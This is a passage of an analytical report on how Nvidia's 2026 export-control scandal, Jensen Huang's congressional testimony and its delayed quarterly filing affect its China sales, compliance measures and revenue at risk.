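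Chen estimated that Chinese companies could keep their current services running for six to twelve months on the H20s and H200s they already had. Smaller developers that rely on rented computing are feeling the strain sooner. Reuters reported that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model and that Moonshot had warned its major releases could take more than a year instead of six months. American measures can slow China's progress considerably even if, as Global Times claims, they won't stop it.

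### Beijing's own limits on Nvidia

The Chinese government had been restricting Nvidia purchases well before the November rule. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip in July 2025. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. That month, China's competition regulator said a preliminary investigation had found that Nvidia broke the conditions attached to its purchase of Mellanox.

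Reuters also reported that in November 2025 officials told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. In January 2026, the week the US rule allowing H200 sales took effect, Chinese customs officers told agents that the H200 could not enter the country, according to Reuters. The first deliveries arrived only in August, after Beijing had relented.

For much of 2026, an American licence was not enough for Nvidia to make a sale. These measures also weaken the foreign ministry's complaint about politicising trade, since Beijing was telling its own companies which chips they could buy, partly on security grounds. The companies seem to have had different preferences from Beijing's, since they kept renting Nvidia's newer chips abroad, where the import limits did not apply.

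## How was the hearing expected to affect Nvidia's China strategy?

Jensen Huang's testimony was likely to bring Nvidia more scrutiny and weaken his case for selling more to China, but the company had little revenue at immediate risk there. Licensed sales of data centre chips to China made up about 2% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 25 October, and the company had stopped shipping those chips before he testified.

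Before the scandal, Nvidia sold licensed chips to China, supplied data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese developers, and lobbied Washington for permission to sell more. Nvidia might not consider its sales to those data centres part of a China strategy, since many were lawful exports to companies in Singapore or Malaysia. These sales are probably worth more than the licensed ones, but Nvidia doesn't publish a figure for them.

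### What Nvidia earns from China

Licensed sales to China grew quickly just before they stopped. According to Nvidia's report for the quarter to 26 July 2026, reproduced by opencapital.sh, shipments of Hopper data centre products to China were less than 1% of data centre revenue, or less than $890 million. They reached $2.4 billion in the next quarter, for which Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion.

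These sales were also less profitable than they looked. Nvidia told investors it had been unable to make its Chinese customers pay any of the 25% tariff on H200s. If customs charged the tariff on the full sale price, it would have cost Nvidia up to $600 million on $2.4 billion of sales. The company had already taken a $400 million charge in the first half of the year for H200 inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed.

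For the current quarter, Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, with no data centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That assumption alone is weak evidence, because Nvidia assumed the same for the previous quarter and then made the $2.4 billion in China sales. Kress's statement that shipments had stopped is better evidence.

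Nvidia's total revenue from Chinese companies is considerably larger. The figures below come from its annual accounts, as excerpted by edgar.tools, and its report for the July quarter. They group revenue by where Nvidia's direct customer is headquartered.

| Customer's headquarters | Year to January 2024 | Year to January 2025 | Year to January 2026 | Half-year to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
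| United States | $31.5bn | $77.5bn | $149.6bn | $123.8bn |
| Taiwan | $14.9bn | $23.6bn | $42.3bn | $39.0bn |
| China, including Hong Kong | $12.3bn | $25.0bn | $19.7bn | $12.4bn |
| Other | $2.1bn | $4.4bn | $4.3bn | $2.6bn |
| China's share of the total | 20% | 19% | 9% | 7% |

China's share of Nvidia's sales has fallen by almost two-thirds, mostly because sales elsewhere grew fast. In the July quarter, Chinese companies bought $7.9 billion of Nvidia's products. Some of these were gaming and workstation chips that Nvidia can sell without a licence, but they can hardly account for the whole sum, because Nvidia's edge computing business, which includes them, took in only $7.2 billion worldwide. Some of the rest may have come from Chinese server makers that build machines for customers in other countries.

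The accounts are even less helpful on Southeast Asia, which has no separate row. If a Singaporean company buys directly from Nvidia, the sale should appear under "Other", but if it buys finished servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, the revenue appears under Taiwan.

Senators Warren and Wyden put Megaspeed's purchases at nearly $12 billion between March 2024 and June 2025. Nvidia's entire "Other" revenue from late January 2024 to late July 2025 was $6.4 billion. If the senators are right, Nvidia must have recorded at least $5.6 billion of Megaspeed's purchases under countries it lists separately, unless their total includes a lot of server makers' own parts and profit. Nvidia's accounts also can't show how much computing power Megaspeed or any similar company rented to Chinese developers.

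Lobbying could be worth more to Nvidia than its existing sales in China, although it brings in no revenue directly. Huang complained in 2025 that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). If he meant $50 billion a year, Nvidia's best recent quarter of licensed sales captured about a fifth of it. Nvidia therefore doesn't yet have most of the Chinese business it wants, and it needs Washington's permission to get it.

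### Huang's case for selling to China

Huang told House members on 1 December that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, and that the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". In rough outline, he argued that Chinese companies will buy AI chips from someone, so if they can't buy from Nvidia, Huawei will get their money and use it to improve its products. Chinese developers would then write software for Huawei's chips instead of for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Once Huawei had good chips and plenty of software for them, it could sell both to the rest of the world.

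Nvidia has an obvious financial interest in this conclusion, but the argument deserves an answer on its merits.

Critics' best reply to the first step is that Huawei has a protected market at home largely because Beijing wants it to have one. Nvidia's report for the July quarter supports them. The company told investors that the Chinese government had encouraged customers to buy from Chinese competitors, and that Nvidia had shipped only a fraction of the H200s its American licences allowed. Huang could reply that Beijing relented in August and sales then jumped, which suggests that Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. But Beijing can change its mind again, so a policy of keeping China dependent on American chips would need China's cooperation.

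The software step is stronger. Moving a large model from one company's chips to another's is expensive, and developers seldom want to do it twice. Chen Jing, the Chinese technology analyst, told Global Times in November that Nvidia's CUDA advantage would weaken once customers could run their models reliably on other suppliers' chips. In June, Huawei and a unit of China Mobile tested Huawei's Ascend processors on a live telecoms network, using long inputs of the kind the H200 handles well. One test is weak evidence that Huawei has caught up, and a state-controlled newspaper had reason to publicise it. But Huang says American controls encourage this sort of work.

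Supporters of the controls can accept all of this and still oppose the sales. A shipment of H200s can help a Chinese laboratory train a model within months, whereas any benefit to the United States from Chinese developers' dependence on CUDA would take years to appear. Chinese companies could also buy Nvidia's chips now while they prepare to use Huawei's later.

The last step works only if Huawei can make enough good chips to export in large numbers, and it currently can't easily meet demand at home. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping America's lead. If those controls work, they limit Huawei whether or not Nvidia sells to China, but Huang's warning about exports becomes much more serious if they fail.

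Huang's position is also closer to his critics' than the hearing made it seem. In his written statement to the Senate, he said that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. His critics want that too, but they disagree with him about how large the American lead should be and which chips Nvidia can sell without giving too much of it away. Requiring that America get the most advanced chips first is a fairly weak restriction. Nvidia has begun shipping Vera Rubin, its successor to Blackwell, so Huang could argue that selling Blackwell to China would be consistent with his principle.

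The hearing weakened an assumption behind this economic argument, that limits on chip sales can be enforced, though it did not refute the economics. Huang accepts that national security requires some limits, and he told the House that America is stronger when its companies compete within them. Two days later he told the Senate that smuggling was taking place and that no company could stop it alone. A senator who was willing to let China have H200s under strict conditions now has more reason to doubt that the conditions would hold.

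### What Nvidia has changed

Nvidia has created two executive jobs, a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence. Its board has set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, which the company announced on 17 November. Huang also told senators that he would have the chief security officer report directly to him and would strengthen physical security, cybersecurity and training.

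The compliance job fills an obvious gap. Nvidia had operated for 33 years without a dedicated chief compliance officer, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026), and Huang and Teter gave Congress different accounts of who ran export compliance. A chief compliance officer could not plausibly deny responsibility for it.

The officer might not have been able to stop sales to Megaspeed. Huang's statement doesn't specify who the officer will report to. An officer who reported to Huang would have been in a difficult position, because Megaspeed's head was having a relationship with him. The board committee could help by giving the officer someone else to go to, provided its members meet the officer without Huang.

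Huang did not describe the intelligence job. Whoever holds it will presumably look into who owns Nvidia's customers and how smugglers work, which the existing compliance staff may not have had the time or skills to do.

The change most likely to affect sales is Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring software that Nvidia is making compulsory for foreign companies that rent out AI computing power. Software like this runs on a customer's servers and reports on the chips inside them. If a data centre in Malaysia has bought 2,000 chips and the software reports only 1,950, Nvidia can ask what happened to the other 50. Teter indicated that a gap like this might not have made him suspect smuggling in 2025. If some of the missing chips later appeared in reports from another country, that would be good evidence of diversion.

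But like other location checks, the software doesn't work on a machine that is offline, so it would not have shown what was in the boxes that Megaspeed refused to open. A smuggler could also wipe a server before using it. Nvidia would see that the chips had stopped reporting, but chips also stop reporting when they break, lose power or sit in storage. The software's value therefore depends on how Nvidia responds. It could send an inspector within days and stop supplying the customer if the chips can't be found, or it could accept an emailed explanation.

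It is also poorly suited to checking remote access, because a report that a chip is busy does not show who is using it. Nvidia would need the data centre's customer records to identify the user.

In its report for the July quarter, Nvidia warned that government requirements for tracking and throttling could introduce vulnerabilities into its chips and put customers off. Making its own monitoring compulsory a few months later was less inconsistent with that warning than it sounds. Nvidia had objected mainly to features built into the chip that could disable it remotely, and software that only reports is less intrusive, although some foreign customers may not care about the difference.

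### The delayed quarterly report

Nvidia missed its deadline of Friday 4 December, the day after the Senate hearing, to file its full report for the quarter to 25 October with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In a notice signed by Kress, the company admitted to material weaknesses, flaws in its financial controls serious enough that a significant error might go undetected. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company blamed senior management in the notice for having "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top". Senior managers had also not reported relationships that Nvidia's code of conduct required them to disclose.

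An executive's affair can matter to a company's auditors. They can't check every transaction, so they rely partly on managers to follow the company's rules and disclose conflicts of interest. If an executive hides a relationship with someone at a customer, the auditor doesn't know to look more closely at deals with that customer. On learning of it, the auditor may also wonder what else the executive has left out.

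On the day of the hearing, Nvidia decided that investors should no longer rely on its managers' earlier conclusion that its financial controls were sound, or on a report on those controls by its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers. It did not withdraw its accounts. Nvidia said the weaknesses in its controls had not caused a misstatement in its past financial statements, but warned that they could cause one in future.

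Kress told a UBS conference on 1 December that "we do still expect, of course, to be on time". Huang and Teter then spent three days answering questions in Congress, and Nvidia said in its notice that it was reassessing its disclosures after the hearings. The testimony therefore contributed to the delay, though it was probably not the only cause, because the board had been investigating since 8 November and its inquiry had grown.

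The inquiry began with Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. It now also covers his relationships with Nvidia employees, possible breaches of export rules, and a relationship between Ajay "Jay" Puri, Nvidia's former head of field operations, and a former sales leader at the server maker Super Micro. Teter said Puri was among the executives who discussed Singapore's investigation of Alice Huang with her in 2025. The US government has alleged that a Super Micro co-founder took part in chip smuggling, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). Nvidia has not said that any of these relationships affected a sale.

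The most important item in the notice for Nvidia's China strategy may be a review of whether "certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan" complied with US rules. Many of the companies that build servers with Nvidia's chips are Taiwanese, and customers based in Taiwan accounted for 28% of Nvidia's revenue in the July quarter. Nvidia did not say what had prompted the review. But if it found that chips sent from Taiwan had not reached their intended buyers, Nvidia might have to monitor its server makers much more closely, as well as those companies' customers.

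Nvidia has indicated that it will file its quarterly report by Wednesday 9 December, within the five-day extension that SEC rules treat as on time. It last missed a quarterly deadline in 2006, during a review of its stock options. That delay lasted several weeks and put the company at risk of removal from the Nasdaq exchange, and Nvidia later corrected three years of accounts. Its assurance about past statements is useful but not final, because the board's inquiry is still going on. The SEC is also looking into Nvidia's accounting, according to a Reuters report cited by MarketWatch.

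The late report should include a geographic breakdown for the quarter in which Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China. It may also describe the risk of smuggling differently. In its previous quarterly report, Nvidia warned that reports of diversion could hurt its business even when they were "unsubstantiated and untrue". Nvidia would find it hard to repeat that wording after Huang's testimony unless it also acknowledged that some diversion is real.

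### What analysts expected

Policy forecasts were mostly gloomy for Nvidia. On 4 December, Nix reported in TIME that more congressional scrutiny could follow. A Wall Street analyst told CBS News, "The knives are going to get sharpened" (CBS News' *Nvidia faces even more heat after Jensen Huang's rocky Senate hearing* (2026)). Mowshowitz, who favours tighter export controls, wrote that Huang had further antagonised the Senate when he needed to show humility. These forecasts concern political pressure, which is easier to predict than how Congress or the Commerce Department will respond to it. They still matter to Nvidia's plans because the company needs Washington's approval to sell more, and opponents there could make that approval harder to get.

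Before the scandal, in its report for the July quarter, Nvidia warned investors that the Remote Access Security Act could prohibit cloud services for any company with a Chinese parent, and that this could materially affect Nvidia's business. The warning shows that Nvidia considered remote access by Chinese customers important to its sales, but not that it thought a ban likely, since companies have a legal incentive to list every serious risk.

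Fewer people forecast revenue. Chen said before the hearing that longer licensing processes could delay data centre projects in Southeast Asia and Latin America, which could cost Nvidia more than losing one quarter's sales to China. His reasoning is sound, since a data centre operator that waits months for chips may lose its own customers or buy from another supplier. However, he was speaking to a newspaper that wants readers to think American controls hurt American companies.

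Investors reacted more visibly to the delayed filing than to any news about China. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% on 4 December after the news site Semafor reported that the filing would probably be late, and another 3.5% after the market closed. That left them almost 45% below their record high of 6 October. The hearing and the filing explain only part of the 4 December drop. Mowshowitz pointed out that other chip stocks fell too, possibly because of disappointing revenue figures from OpenAI.

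Gil Luria, head of technology research at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, was fairly relaxed about the delay because he thought Nvidia most likely needed time to add disclosures based on Huang's testimony. He said investors would worry more about corrections to past accounts. After reading the notice, he told MarketWatch that it "appears to remove the bigger risk". Brokerages earn money when investors trade, so they have some reason to comment but no obvious reason to favour either view. His reading of the notice is reasonable as long as the board's inquiry doesn't find an error.

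Specialists who weren't promoting a brokerage were a little more critical. Olga Usvyatsky, who writes an accounting newsletter, said the material weakness was expected but the notice was "unusually informative". Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia University, called the delay "a pretty unusual step" for such a large company and said it reflected the chaos there. Neither predicted how the share price would move.

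S&P Global Ratings, a credit rating agency, had put Nvidia on watch for a possible downgrade in the week before the delay, saying that Huang's departure and return exposed weaknesses in management and board oversight. The warning is more notable because companies usually pay for their own ratings, which gives agencies some incentive to be lenient. A downgrade would probably not restrict Nvidia much, since it had $56.6 billion in cash and similar holdings in July, against $33.5 billion in long-term notes.

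Mowshowitz argues that even the most generous account of Huang's conduct would justify dismissing almost any chief executive, but that Huang made himself hard to replace by running Nvidia through personal relationships and not planning for a successor. That is a harsh description of a company built around its founder, but the share price supports the idea that investors think they need him.

The board's inquiry is probably a greater threat to Huang than the hearing was. Nvidia has already accepted that senior managers broke its disclosure rules. If the inquiry found that Huang had also broken export law, or had misled the directors when they reinstated him, the directors would have trouble keeping him even with Trump's support. A finding that he had only hidden affairs would probably do him less harm, because the directors already knew that when they reinstated him.

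### Revenue at risk

The estimate below shows roughly what different policies would cost Nvidia. It starts from the company's figures for the quarter to 25 October, when revenue was $115.8 billion and licensed Hopper sales to China were $2.4 billion.

Under present rules, Nvidia loses nothing if it resumes those sales at the same pace, and $2.4 billion a quarter if it doesn't. A complete halt to China licences would prevent it from resuming them, and so would cost the same $2.4 billion a quarter. Nvidia would lose nothing against its forecast for the current quarter in either case, because the forecast already excludes these sales.

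The cost of stricter checks on Asian buyers is harder to estimate because Nvidia doesn't report sales to them. One guide is Megaspeed, which spent about $2.25 billion a quarter if it bought $12 billion of chips in 16 months. If Nvidia has the equivalent of five customers of that size among Asian data centres that serve Chinese developers, they would spend $11.25 billion a quarter, or nearly a tenth of Nvidia's revenue. If licensing officials then refused or delayed between a quarter and half of those sales, Nvidia would lose between $2.8 billion and $5.6 billion a quarter.

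| Outcome | Assumption | Quarterly revenue at risk | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | Licensed China sales resume fully or not at all | $0 to $2.4bn | 0% to 2.1% |
| Stricter checks on Asian buyers | Nvidia loses 25% to 50% of $11.25bn in sales | $2.8bn to $5.6bn | 2.4% to 4.9% |
| Halt to China licences | Licensed China sales stay at zero | $2.4bn | 2.1% |

If Washington both halted the licences and tightened the checks, the combined loss would be between $5.2 billion and $8 billion a quarter, or 4.5% to 6.9% of revenue.

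The number of customers is a guess, and the estimated cost changes in proportion to it. With two customers of Megaspeed's size instead of five, stricter checks would cost between $1.1 billion and $2.3 billion, less than a halt to the licences would. Some of this loss may come even without a new law, because the rule of 16 November already requires licences for many of these sales.

The real losses could be smaller, at least at first. Nvidia could probably sell many of the Blackwell chips meant for Malaysia to U.S. buyers instead, since it told investors in its July-quarter report that it was short of supply for some products. It would have more trouble finding new buyers for H200s, which are two generations old.

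Over several years, a loss of Asian customers would be more serious. Nvidia has raised its supply commitments from $279 billion in July to $390 billion because it expects demand to keep growing. If American demand slowed, Nvidia would want customers in Asia to buy the excess supply, but they might still be waiting for licences or have switched to Huawei.
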